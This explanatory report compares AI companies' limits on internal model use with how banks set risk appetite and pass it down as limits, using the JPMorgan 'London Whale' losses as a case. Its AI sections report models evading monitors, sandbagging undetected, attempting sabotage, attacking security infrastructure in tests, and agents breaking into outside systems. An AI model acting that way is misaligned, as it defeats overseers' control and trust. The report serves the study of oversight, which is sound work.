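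It is harder to say how much of this was due to the threshold, because the attack on Hugging Face had happened only weeks before. OpenAI cites both the attack and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In the research workloads OpenAI analysed, most of the computing power that Astra lost went to the company's other models.

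After the episode, OpenAI adopted a rule that works much like a bank's response to a breach. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small unit of text, that it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. If the system finds that an agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI applies this monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

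This rule is the closest to an enforceable limit in any of the company documents. It has a measurable trigger, a deadline and a response that OpenAI set in advance. Its numerical limits are lengths of time, though, and an agent could have about an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause. How much harm it could do in that hour depends on what it can reach, so OpenAI combined the rule with stronger isolation from the internet and other networks.

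The rule also depends on monitors that can detect what an agent is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives mixed evidence on this. In a simulation with over 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. Fewer flags could therefore mean that agents behave better or that the monitors catch less. OpenAI believes that Astra is better behaved, and its other tests support that.

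OpenAI has since moved further towards separate rules for internal use. In September it proposed, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, but doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which treats research, internal deployment and external deployment separately. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation for research, and on alignment testing and close monitoring for internal deployment. For public products it adds protection against misuse at scale. OpenAI thus already chooses different safeguards for internal and external use, which is much of what separate limits would require.

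### Waits and reviews before internal use

In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for every new frontier model, regardless of capability, as an experiment. During the wait, staff can't use the model for capabilities research, meaning work that makes later models more capable, but they can use it for other internal work. This gives Anthropic a chance to find faults that show up within days of ordinary use before the model can pass them on to a successor. The wait is too short for problems that take longer to discover, as the January intrusion did.

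Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, as it did with Model 2. OpenAI has introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation for Astra and similar models, meaning a bad result can stop internal use from starting.

Neither the wait nor the review sets a level of risk. A fixed wait ends on the same day whatever the tests show, unless somebody has decided in advance what result would extend it. A review can end in refusal, but two reviewers could follow the rules, look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Both procedures still have some value. A fixed wait, for example, is easy to check, and staff can't avoid it with an optimistic estimate.

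A blocking evaluation comes closer to a limit because it needs some kind of pass mark, but OpenAI's overview does not give one. The company has published results that could serve as key risk indicators, which are measurements used as proxies for the risk. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI could bar any model from starting internal work if it fails more than a set share of such runs. Someone would still have to estimate how often a model that barely passed would attack real systems, and how much damage it would do.

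Companies' requirements for internal use varied widely in 2025. That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how much safety testing they required before "broad internal deployment" of their most advanced models. OpenAI replied that models at the Critical level, or forecast to reach it, would need additional safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. Another company had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment. A third said it made the same effort for internal as for external deployment.

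The companies also reported different timing for external safety tests. One said the tests had finished before broad internal deployment, and another said they had finished afterwards. A third had completed only the tests for situational awareness, scheming and hacking beforehand. Tests that finish after staff have started using a model can still protect customers, but they are too late to inform the decision on internal use.

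Two companies said they gave access to helpful-only models only to staff with a legitimate research need, and only for a limited time. One also applied misuse filters to internal work, while the other logged all internal inputs and outputs and kept them for at least 30 days. Neither selected the options for analysing all internal interactions or for live monitoring. The answers are self-reported, so they are evidence of what the companies were willing to claim. They are also out of date in at least one case, because within a year OpenAI had a Critical model and was monitoring all agentic use of it.

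### How much harm, and how likely

OpenAI describes the harm it wants to prevent most specifically, as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic relies on the plain meaning of "catastrophic" and deliberately avoids a statutory definition. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, however, it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19.

All three companies describe likelihood in words instead of numbers. OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google wants to reduce it to an "acceptable level", and Anthropic recommends a "strong argument". One OpenAI official could take "sufficiently minimize" to mean a chance of one in 100 per year, another could take it to mean one in a million, which is 10,000 times lower, and both could claim to follow the policy. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective,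 and it also wants safeguards to balance safety with innovation.

The numbers in these policies mostly describe what models can do rather than how much risk the companies accept. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company revised and then declared met in 2026, covers models that could replace its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes a fivefold increase in speed.

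Since the standards are vague, a lot depends on who applies them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the risk report only when the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers pose similar risks anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A bank's directors, by contrast, should approve the level of risk itself before managers make decisions within it.

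OpenAI's policy also lets it lower its requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Google likewise considers what other public models can do when it assesses misuse. It leaves this factor out of its list for misalignment and AI research, which seems right for internal use, because a rival's poorly safeguarded model may mean that another public release adds less danger, but it doesn't make Google's own research agents safer.

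Other companies' policies are no more precise about likelihood. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al.), published by the French non-profit SaferAI in December 2025, scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the 12 policies would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies defined a quantitative risk tolerance or named a capability level at which they would pause development. Anthropic and Google have since issued new versions of their policies, but neither added a probability.

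xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is unusual in having published numerical criteria for accepting risk. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons, before deployment. It also requires a "dishonesty rate" of less than one in two on a test called MASK. That test first establishes what a model believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else, and counts how often it lies.

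Staff can measure these limits and a model can fail them, but they measure behaviour on a fixed set of questions. If a model answered 5% of restricted queries at random, a user who tried 20 different wordings would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Any harm would depend on how good the answer was and who was asking. The two figures are also poorly suited to internal use. A helpful-only model would fail the first criterion by design. The honesty criterion is more relevant, because staff rely on agents' reports of their own work, but an agent that lied in 49% of the high-pressure cases would pass.

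### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, turns parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. Its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations. A capable model can fall below that compute threshold if its developer trained it efficiently.

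Such a developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends a summary of its assessments of internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The public doesn't see these summaries because the Act exempts them from California's public records law.

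The Act also requires developers to report any model that deceives them in order to undermine their controls or monitoring, even if nobody outside the company has used it. The rule applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

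California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The dollar threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, so an internal agent that caused $20 billion of damage would exceed the legal threshold but not OpenAI's. Perhaps for this reason, companies tend to deal with the law in separate documents. Anthropic does so explicitly, and OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* whose list of crimes that a model might commit closely follows SB 53's definition. In that document, OpenAI says only that its risk assessment "may" take place during development as well as after deployment.

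For likelihood, the Act refers to a "foreseeable and material risk". It neither defines how probable a risk must be to count as material nor requires companies to do so. A developer could comply with a summary that rated the risk from internal use as "low". A developer that put a numerical limit in its framework would have to keep to that limit, and the state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

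New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have set a limit on risk, though a vague one, by forbidding developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments in 2026 removed that limit and brought the Act close to California's SB 53. Developers must publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, the Act lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

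### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this group. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

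The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which providers can sign to help show that they comply, has more detailed rules on accepting risk than either of the American laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. For the main systemic risks, which include loss of control, signatories must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on a model's capabilities, with at least one tier above any the model has reached. They must also explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. They may go ahead with development, sale or use only if they find the risks acceptable.

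This resembles the way a bank turns a general decision about risk into measurable limits, and it covers development and use as well as sale. But each company chooses its own tiers, and a score on a test of hacking ability could serve as one. Signatories may add risk estimates to the tiers, but this is optional. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the Code allows verbal estimates such as "unlikely" and "high", so a company can comply without stating a numerical probability. The Code is still more demanding than SB 53, where the only figures for harm are those in the legislature's definition of a catastrophe.

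It is disputed whether the EU AI Act applies to a model that only its developer uses. The Act's duties for general-purpose models arise when a company places a model on the EU market. Recital 97, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the Act, excludes a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if this use doesn't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that research is such a process. But Anthropic's internal models write software and training data for later models, some of which are sold, so a regulator could argue that the internal models are essential to a product.

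The Act also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. In the memorandum on internal deployment and the AI Act, Pistillo gives four readings of the Act's scope that would cover internal deployment, then examines objections based on these exemptions.

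The exemption for purely scientific work seems a poor fit for a company whose research agents help build commercial products. The exemption for work before release is broader and probably more useful to developers, but an agent that spends months working on its developer's codebase seems more like a tool in use than the subject of an experiment. The argument that the law covers internal use is strongest when the same model is also on sale in Europe, because the provider's duties then extend to risks from its use, and weakest for a model like Model 2, which has no outside users.

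Even a broad reading would leave practical difficulties. Kwon and Casper argue that unclear scope can let internal systems escape regulation, and that a one-time assessment will miss the changes a developer keeps making afterwards. Regulators may not even know there is anything to assess.

The Commission may soon have to take a position on whether the Act covers companies' internal tests of their models. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after agents from both companies had entered other organisations' systems. Some lawyers argued that the Act did not cover such tests because of its research exemption. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The exemption for work before release does not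 cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could say that they had meant to run simulations, though their agents broke into real systems.

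## How do banks set risk appetite and pass it down as limits?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had many numerical limits, but few had decided how much risk to take in total. A trading desk might have a limit on its daily losses even though the directors had never asked how much the bank could lose if its trades, loans and investments all went wrong in the same month.

The New York Fed's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (2009) announced that supervisors from seven countries had found underlying weaknesses in banks' governance and incentives, despite some recent progress. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010) recalls that there was little evidence that directors had received definitive information on how their bank's actual risk compared with its appetite. Most directors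 and senior managers had not actively stated, measured and kept to an acceptable level of risk, although the banks had rated their own practices as fully or partly in line with what supervisors recommended.

Supervisors wanted a written risk appetite so that directors could compare the bank's risks with it and have grounds for refusing profitable business. The group interviewed 14 large institutions and heard of two cases in which this had worked. One bank left a profitable business that it did not understand well, because its statement required its leaders to understand every risk they took. That business later caused large losses at other banks. Another bank halved its stock of subprime assets before the crisis because it had a principle of shrinking activities outside its core business. These are the banks' own accounts, and some other banks could not name a decision that their framework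 had changed. Both successes also relied on principles expressed in words rather than numerical limits.

In 2011 the Financial Stability Board concluded that few banks had risk appetite frameworks that they and their supervisors could measure and act on. Its 2013 principles describe how a bank should turn a decision about total risk into limits on individual units.

### From capacity to a written statement

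A hypothetical bank has $10 billion of capital, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require it to keep at least $6 billion, so it can lose $4 billion before breaching that requirement. This is its risk capacity. The directors decide that the bank should lose no more than $2.5 billion in a severe recession or market panic, and this is its risk appetite. The remaining $1.5 billion is there in case the estimates are wrong or something unforeseen happens.

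The directors then approve a statement that expresses this decision in quantities the bank can monitor, such as earnings, capital and cash. The Financial Stability Board wants the statement to cover both normal and stressed conditions, because some risks don't show up in a good year. The invented bank might accept a loss of $100 million in an ordinary quarter and $2.5 billion in a crisis. The Board's example of a cash stress is a bank that loses access to all unsecured borrowing for up to 12 months and still has to meet its expected payments.

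The bank checks the crisis figure with a stress test. Its staff choose a scenario, perhaps a 30% fall in house prices with 10% unemployment, estimate the loss on each group of loans and investments, and add up the results. Banks often don't assign the scenario a probability. They therefore manage some of their largest risks with a limit, set by the directors, on losses in a recession that severe, but without the probability that a full risk tolerance would include.

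Other risks, including damage to the bank's reputation, misconduct and money laundering, are hard to express as a loss. The statement covers these in words, for example by ruling out certain kinds of customer. The Board still wants limits on them to be measurable, if only through a qualitative assessment. Some banks use substitutes such as customer measures and surveys of employee satisfaction, according to IACPM/PwC's *Risk Appetite Frameworks* (2014), a survey of 78 banks and other financial institutions by a trade association and a consulting firm. These substitutes can be weak, since high employee satisfaction doesn't rule out money laundering.

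About half of the institutions surveyed kept their firm-wide risk appetite statement short, with some general principles and five to ten numerical targets. A third of the institutions had a much more detailed statement.

### What value at risk measures

For trading desks, the best-known measure is *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a set period. If a desk has a one-day value at risk of $20 million at 99% confidence, it should lose more than $20 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. In symbols, if L is the loss over the period and α is the confidence level, value at risk is the smallest amount ℓ for which

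P(L > ℓ) ≤ 1 − α.

A bank can calculate a desk's value at risk by working out what its present holdings would have gained or lost from the market price changes on each of the past 500 trading days. The sixth-largest loss is the value at risk at 99% confidence, because only five days in 500 were worse. If gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the bank can instead multiply their standard deviation by 2.33. A standard deviation of $8.6 million gives a value at risk of about $20 million.

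A limit on value at risk has all four parts of a quantified tolerance: a harm, a probability, a period and an activity. The bank can also test the figure against the desk's actual losses. If the desk loses more than $20 million on ten days in a year, the model is probably wrong. The bank cannot do the same test within a year for an event expected once in a century.

Value at risk doesn't measure how bad the worst days are. Suppose a desk earns a small daily fee for insuring others against an event that has a 0.5% chance of happening each day and would cost the desk $1 billion. Its value at risk at 99% confidence is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. If the bank has three such desks insuring against independent events, the chance that at least one has to pay on a given day is 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%, so their combined value at risk is about $1 billion. With a limit of $20 million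 per desk, each desk would appear to be taking no risk, but their combined value at risk would be 50 times the limit for one desk.

Value at risk can also mislead when recent prices have been unusually calm, or when the bank can't sell its holdings within the period, so banks also use stress tests. Another measure, *expected shortfall*, is the average loss on the worst days. For one of the insuring desks, it would be $500 million at 99% confidence. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, chose expected shortfall to replace value at risk in its rules on trading risk.

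In the IACPM/PwC survey, regulatory capital ranked first among binding measures for whole institutions, and value at risk ranked well down the list. For lower-level business lines, value at risk ranked second, behind limits on concentration, which is too much exposure to one borrower, region or type of asset. This makes sense because a trading desk's holdings change daily and have market prices, while most of a bank's loans do neither.

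### Dividing the total

The invented bank has three units. One lends to households and businesses, one trades bonds and shares with clients, and one invests the bank's own funds. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer set a limit on how much each unit could lose in the scenario that is worst for that unit. The limits are $1.6 billion for lending, $0.6 billion for client trading and $0.9 billion for investing the bank's own funds.

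These limits add up to $3.1 billion, although the directors accepted only $2.5 billion. The table gives the losses, in billions of dollars, if every unit used its whole limit:

| Scenario | Lending | Client trading | Own investments | Whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Jump in interest rates | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Market panic | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

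No scenario costs the bank more than $2.3 billion, because the units do not all have their worst losses in the same one. If the bank had made the limits add up to $2.5 billion, it would have had to cut them by about a fifth and turn away business it had room for. A bank may also let its units' limits add up to more than its overall limit because units seldom use their limits in full at the same time. It then has to monitor its total risk as well as each unit's.

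This relies on the scenarios being right. In a crisis, investments that usually move separately often fall together. If all three units had their worst losses at once, the bank would lose $3.1 billion, which is above its appetite but below its capacity. The Financial Stability Board asks banks to consider how losses in different units could compound one another, and to stress-test the whole institution as well as its parts.

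Large American banks must also satisfy the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Its "heightened standards" (OCC, 2023) require that unit limits, when aggregated, keep risk within the limits in the bank's risk appetite statement. The invented bank could presumably comply by aggregating losses within each scenario, as the table does, but it would fail the requirement if it simply added up its unit limits.

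The head of client trading then divides the unit's $600 million among desks for bonds, shares and currencies. The Board also wants limits for separate legal entities. A foreign subsidiary, for example, can run out of capital while the group has plenty. A trade by that subsidiary would count towards both the subsidiary's limit and the trading unit's.

The Board adds that banks should not base limits strictly on comparison with other banks or default to what regulators allow. OpenAI's policy is more permissive on this point because it allows the company to lower its requirements in response to a rival's release.

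### What banks find hard about passing appetite down

Allocating risk appetite was the most common difficulty in the IACPM/PwC survey, cited by 68% of institutions, and 65% had trouble making it part of actual decisions. Few reported a lack of board support. The frameworks were strongest at the top, where 60% of institutions called theirs "leading" or "highly developed". In lower-level business lines, where staff make most of the daily decisions, 60% thought theirs were less than adequate.

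Nearly every institution passed its risk appetite down at least one level, 72% passed it down two levels, and only 10% reached a fourth level. Many doubted that going further was worth the effort. One respondent thought dividing the appetite among legal entities added no value, and another asked what passing it to front-line officers would even mean.

Part of the problem is translating the bank's overall limits into rules that each team can use. A team that sells mortgages cannot do much with a limit on the bank's stressed capital loss. It needs rules about borrowers' credit scores, the share of loans in one region, or the mix of fixed and adjustable rates. Somebody has to estimate how each of these affects the bank's capital, and those effects change with the economy. If the estimate is wrong, the bank can exceed its risk appetite even when every team follows its rules. The survey suggests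 that institutions that can't do this translation give lower units a statement in words and have more senior staff watch the total.

In at least three quarters of the institutions, business planning staff had little or no part in the risk appetite framework. Planning, budgeting and stress testing often ran on different calendars, and one large bank needed several attempts to synchronise them. Limitations in data and models also kept banks from adding up their risks in different ways, such as by country or product.

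These figures are self-assessments from 2014, mostly by the people responsible for the frameworks, so they may overstate how well the banks were doing. The reported difficulties are more credible because respondents had little reason to exaggerate them. Six years after the crisis, most banks still thought their frameworks were inadequate at the lower levels, even though they could measure risks in a common unit, money, and had long records of past losses.

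### Trading for clients and investing the bank's own funds

Banks set different kinds of limits for trading with clients and for investing their own funds, even when both activities hold the same assets. A client desk buys bonds from customers who want to sell and tries to resell them within days. It typically has daily limits on value at risk, position size and holding time. The unit that invests the bank's own funds may keep a bond for years, so its limits tend to cover the loss from a large change in interest rates, the effect on the bank's income and the credit quality of the borrowers.

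Suppose the client desk and the own-funds unit each hold $100 million of the same government bond, whose price falls by about 8% when interest rates rise by one percentage point. If rates typically move by 0.06 points a day, the bond's one-day value at risk at 99% confidence is about $1.1 million. If the own-funds unit has to allow for a rise of two points, its measured loss is about $16 million. Both figures are valid because the client desk expects to sell the bond before rates can move that far, while the own-funds unit plans to keep it.

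Separate limits give banks a reason to move assets to whichever unit has the looser limit. The Basel Committee's rules therefore restrict transfers between a bank's "trading book" and its "banking book". The bank also includes both holdings in the same stress tests, so a bond counts towards the $2.5 billion total whichever unit holds it.

American law goes further for some activities. The Volcker Rule, enacted after the crisis, bars banks from most short-term trading for their own profit but lets them hold securities to meet the demand they reasonably expect from clients. Market-making desks need limits that reflect this demand and a procedure for approving trades that exceed them. The distinction depends on the purpose of a trade, which is harder to observe than its size. A desk holding far more bonds than its clients are likely to buy may say that it expects demand to rise.

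An AI model used both internally and externally is similar to the bond, because the same model exposes the company to different losses in each use.

### Warnings, breaches and exceptions

A bank needs warning before it reaches a hard limit. The OCC wants limits set at levels that prompt managers and directors to reduce risk before the bank's earnings, cash or capital are in danger, and the Financial Stability Board wants managers to act on exposures that are close to a limit. Banks often set an early-warning level below each limit for this purpose. The gap between the two should depend on how quickly the risk can grow and how long it takes to reduce. For example, a warning at 80% of the limit gives managers little time to act if a desk's exposure can go from 70% to 120% in an hour.

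Suppose the invented bank's client trading unit has a limit of $600 million and a warning level of $480 million, 80% of the limit. A pension fund sells the unit a large block of corporate bonds, which raises the unit's estimated loss in a market panic from $450 million to $500 million. The head of the unit has to tell the risk function how the unit will stay below its limit, but trading continues. That afternoon another client sells to the unit, and the bonds become harder to resell. The estimated loss reaches $660 million, which breaches the limit.

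The unit reports the breach to the chief risk officer, whose staff judge how serious it is. Even if the other units were using their limits in full, the whole bank would lose $2.36 billion in a panic, which is still within its appetite. The unit can get back within its limit by selling bonds or by hedging, which means taking a position that gains when the bonds fall.

Senior managers could also excuse the breach by temporarily raising the unit's limit. The Board's principles allow a higher limit for one unit if the institution stays within its total, for instance because another unit's limit is lowered. The invented bank might let client trading run at $660 million for ten days and cut the limit on own investments from $900 million to $840 million. The exception should have a reason, a named approver and an expiry date, because otherwise it is a new limit.

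If the unit's possible loss had reached $900 million, the bank as a whole could have lost $2.6 billion. That would have breached the risk appetite the directors had set, and managers could not have waived the breach on their own. The directors would have had to be told, and to decide whether the bank should reduce its risk or accept more.

The OCC's standards require banks to decide in advance when to inform the directors, internal audit and the OCC of a breach of a risk limit, depending on its severity. They also require a written description of how the bank has resolved the breach or will resolve it. The consequences for those responsible should reflect the size of the breach and whether it keeps happening, so a trader who exceeds a limit once because prices moved should be treated differently from one who exceeds it every month.

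### Who owns each step

Whoever can grant exceptions controls the real limit, so both sets of rules divide the work among several people:

| Step | Who does it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the total | Three senior officers draft it and the directors approve it | Internal audit and supervisors |
| Divide it into limits | The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer | The directors |
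| Stay within a limit | The head of the unit | The independent risk function |
| Report a breach | The head of the unit and the risk function | Internal audit |
| Cure or excuse a breach | The unit cures it; senior managers or directors approve a higher limit | The directors and internal audit |

Bankers call this arrangement the "three lines of defence". The units that take risks are responsible for managing them. An independent risk function measures the same risks separately and monitors the total. Internal audit takes no part in setting limits and examines whether the system works. An auditor could, for example, recalculate a desk's risk on 50 past days and check that every breach of its limit was reported.

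The independence of a bank's risk managers and auditors depends on who can dismiss or overrule them. Under the OCC's standards, the board or its risk committee approves the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive, who has unrestricted access to both. No executive from a risk-taking unit may oversee the risk function. The risk function must tell the board if its assessment of a material risk differs from the chief executive's, or if the chief executive is not following the risk framework. Internal audit has similar protections and assesses the whole framework at least once a year.

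The standards require the risk function to report to the directors at least quarterly on how the bank's risks compare with its appetite, and more often if the risks are large or volatile. The directors or their risk committee must review the appetite statement at least once a year.

### The American standards are narrowing

The OCC began informally communicating its expectations to large banks in 2010. The OCC (2014) then turned them into formal guidelines, citing the Financial Stability Board's principles. The guidelines cover banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and the OCC can apply them to smaller banks it considers highly complex or unusually risky.

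In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of covered institutions from 38 to eight. It called the standards extremely prescriptive and argued that the burden may be justified only for the largest and most complex banks. Smaller banks would still need sound risk management but could design their own. The OCC also asked whether it should rescind the standards altogether.

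The change is not on the OCC's list of final rules for 2026, which was last updated on 1 September, so the $50 billion threshold still seems to be in force. But policy is clearly moving toward lighter supervision. In April the OCC (2026) rescinded its companion guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from a crisis. In August the OCC and the FDIC told their examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*).

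The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, is also becoming less prescriptive. It had drafted a guide with a chapter on designing and using risk appetite frameworks, but now plans to publish a report on good practices instead, according to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations*.

The OCC argues that examiners have spent too much time on policies and paperwork and too little on the losses that could bring down a bank. A bank can have an excellent risk appetite statement and a terrible loan book. But there is reason to examine governance too. The ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) says that both the global financial crisis and individual bank failures have shown that weak governance can be an early sign of trouble, or even its root cause.

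## Where did the banks' limits fail?

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio that had exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in four months. Credit Suisse, Silicon Valley Bank and Lehman Brothers also exceeded their own limits before the losses they became known for. In each case, people inside the bank knew about the breaches while they could still have reduced the risk.

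JPMorgan's case is the closest to an AI company's internal work because the unit that lost the money invested the bank's own funds and served no clients.

### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. From 2007 it also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives. In a typical credit derivative, one side pays a regular fee, and the other pays out if a company defaults on its debts. The portfolio was meant to make money in a credit crisis, when the bank's loans would be losing money. According to the bank's slides on its own investigation, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the portfolio made a profit every year from 2007 to 2011, about $2 billion in total.

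In late 2011 senior managers told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a measure that determines how much capital regulators require. The traders could have done this by closing contracts, but they instead added new ones that they expected to offset the old, mainly by selling insurance against default by financially strong companies. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. The portfolio's value now depended on the price of insuring strong companies relative to the price of insuring weak ones, and those prices did not move as the traders had expected.

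The CIO had limits or advisory levels on five measures of risk, and the Senate investigators counted over 330 breaches between January and April 2012. That is an average of four per trading day, so the count must include many days when a measure was still too high from an earlier breach. One of the five measures estimated how much the portfolio would gain or lose if the cost of insuring companies changed by a hundredth of a percentage point. By mid-April it was more than ten times its limit.

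Traders and risk staff argued that this measure no longer suited the portfolio. Their argument had merit, because the measure added up contracts on strong and weak companies as if their prices always moved together. But they had no better limit ready, and the portfolio kept growing while they discussed one. JPMorgan's task force found that the CIO had dealt with some of these breaches internally and not told the bank's senior managers enough about the growing risk.

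Another measure, required by new capital rules, gave a much more alarming result. In February it estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion over a year, very close to what the bank eventually lost. The Senate investigators report that a senior risk manager in the CIO dismissed the figure as "garbage".

### A new model during a breach

In January 2012 the CIO exceeded its $95 million limit on value at risk. Its derivatives also pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for several days. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. They expected the breach to end soon, because the CIO was about to introduce a new model that would give a lower value at risk for the same derivatives.

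The new model took effect at the end of January and reduced the CIO's measured value at risk from $132 million to $66 million without the traders selling anything. If the new model gave half the old figure for any portfolio, a $95 million limit now allowed the CIO as much risk as a $190 million limit had before, and nobody had needed to propose an increase.

Part of the reduction came from a mistake. According to the task force's final report, published in January 2013, a spreadsheet was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum. The spreadsheet therefore made prices look half as volatile as they were. JPMorgan Chase had expected a correct version of the model to lower the figure too, though by less. It found the errors in early May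 and went back to the old model.

The CIO had started work on the model in August 2011, before the breach, to prepare for new international capital rules. But the breach gave the unit a reason to want quick approval, and the bank's model reviewers relied largely on test results that the CIO had supplied. If the error had doubled the measured risk instead of lowering it, someone would probably have checked the spreadsheet within days.

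### How the investment bank's limits compared

JPMorgan's investment bank, which served clients, had more detailed limits for its own credit derivatives desk than the CIO had for its portfolio. The CIO's portfolio had no limits of its own on size, types of asset or particular risks. It counted only towards limits for broader groups of the CIO's investments. Under a broad limit, a risky portfolio can go unnoticed inside a large, safe one, because if the safe investments become less risky, the risky ones can grow without breaching the limit.

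The rest of the CIO's oversight was also weaker. The model reviewers assumed that its systems were as robust as those of the client-facing businesses, but staff were copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. The CIO's risk managers were short of resources, several key posts had changed hands, and no strong risk committee backed them. The task force also criticised them for not challenging the traders forcefully.

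The bank said the CIO received less scrutiny because people thought of it as the unit that looked after the bank's investments and offset its other risks, and because the derivatives had made money for five years. Neither was a good reason. A unit meant to reduce risk can still add to it, as the CIO did when its trades grew, and five profitable years are weak evidence about rare losses.

JPMorgan Chase told investors that the affair was "an isolated failure" and that its oversight of client-facing businesses was rigorous. It had an obvious interest in saying so. Its admission that it had watched its Chief Investment Office less closely is more credible, because it was embarrassing and the Senate investigators, who had emails and recorded calls, reached a similar conclusion.

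People outside the bank prompted a review after the limit breaches had failed to. On 23 March, CIO managers told the traders to curtail their trading, but the bank's senior managers asked for a review only in early April, as losses grew and newspapers began to report on the trades. Other traders had noticed the size of the CIO's positions, and the press had nicknamed one CIO employee the "London Whale". AI agents used internally are rarely observed by outsiders in this way.

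Even then, the head of the CIO carried out the review. The unit estimated that its second-quarter result would probably fall between a loss of $250 million and a gain of $350 million. The actual loss was $4.4 billion, nearly 18 times the largest loss in that range. On 30 April the bank's central risk managers took control of the portfolio.

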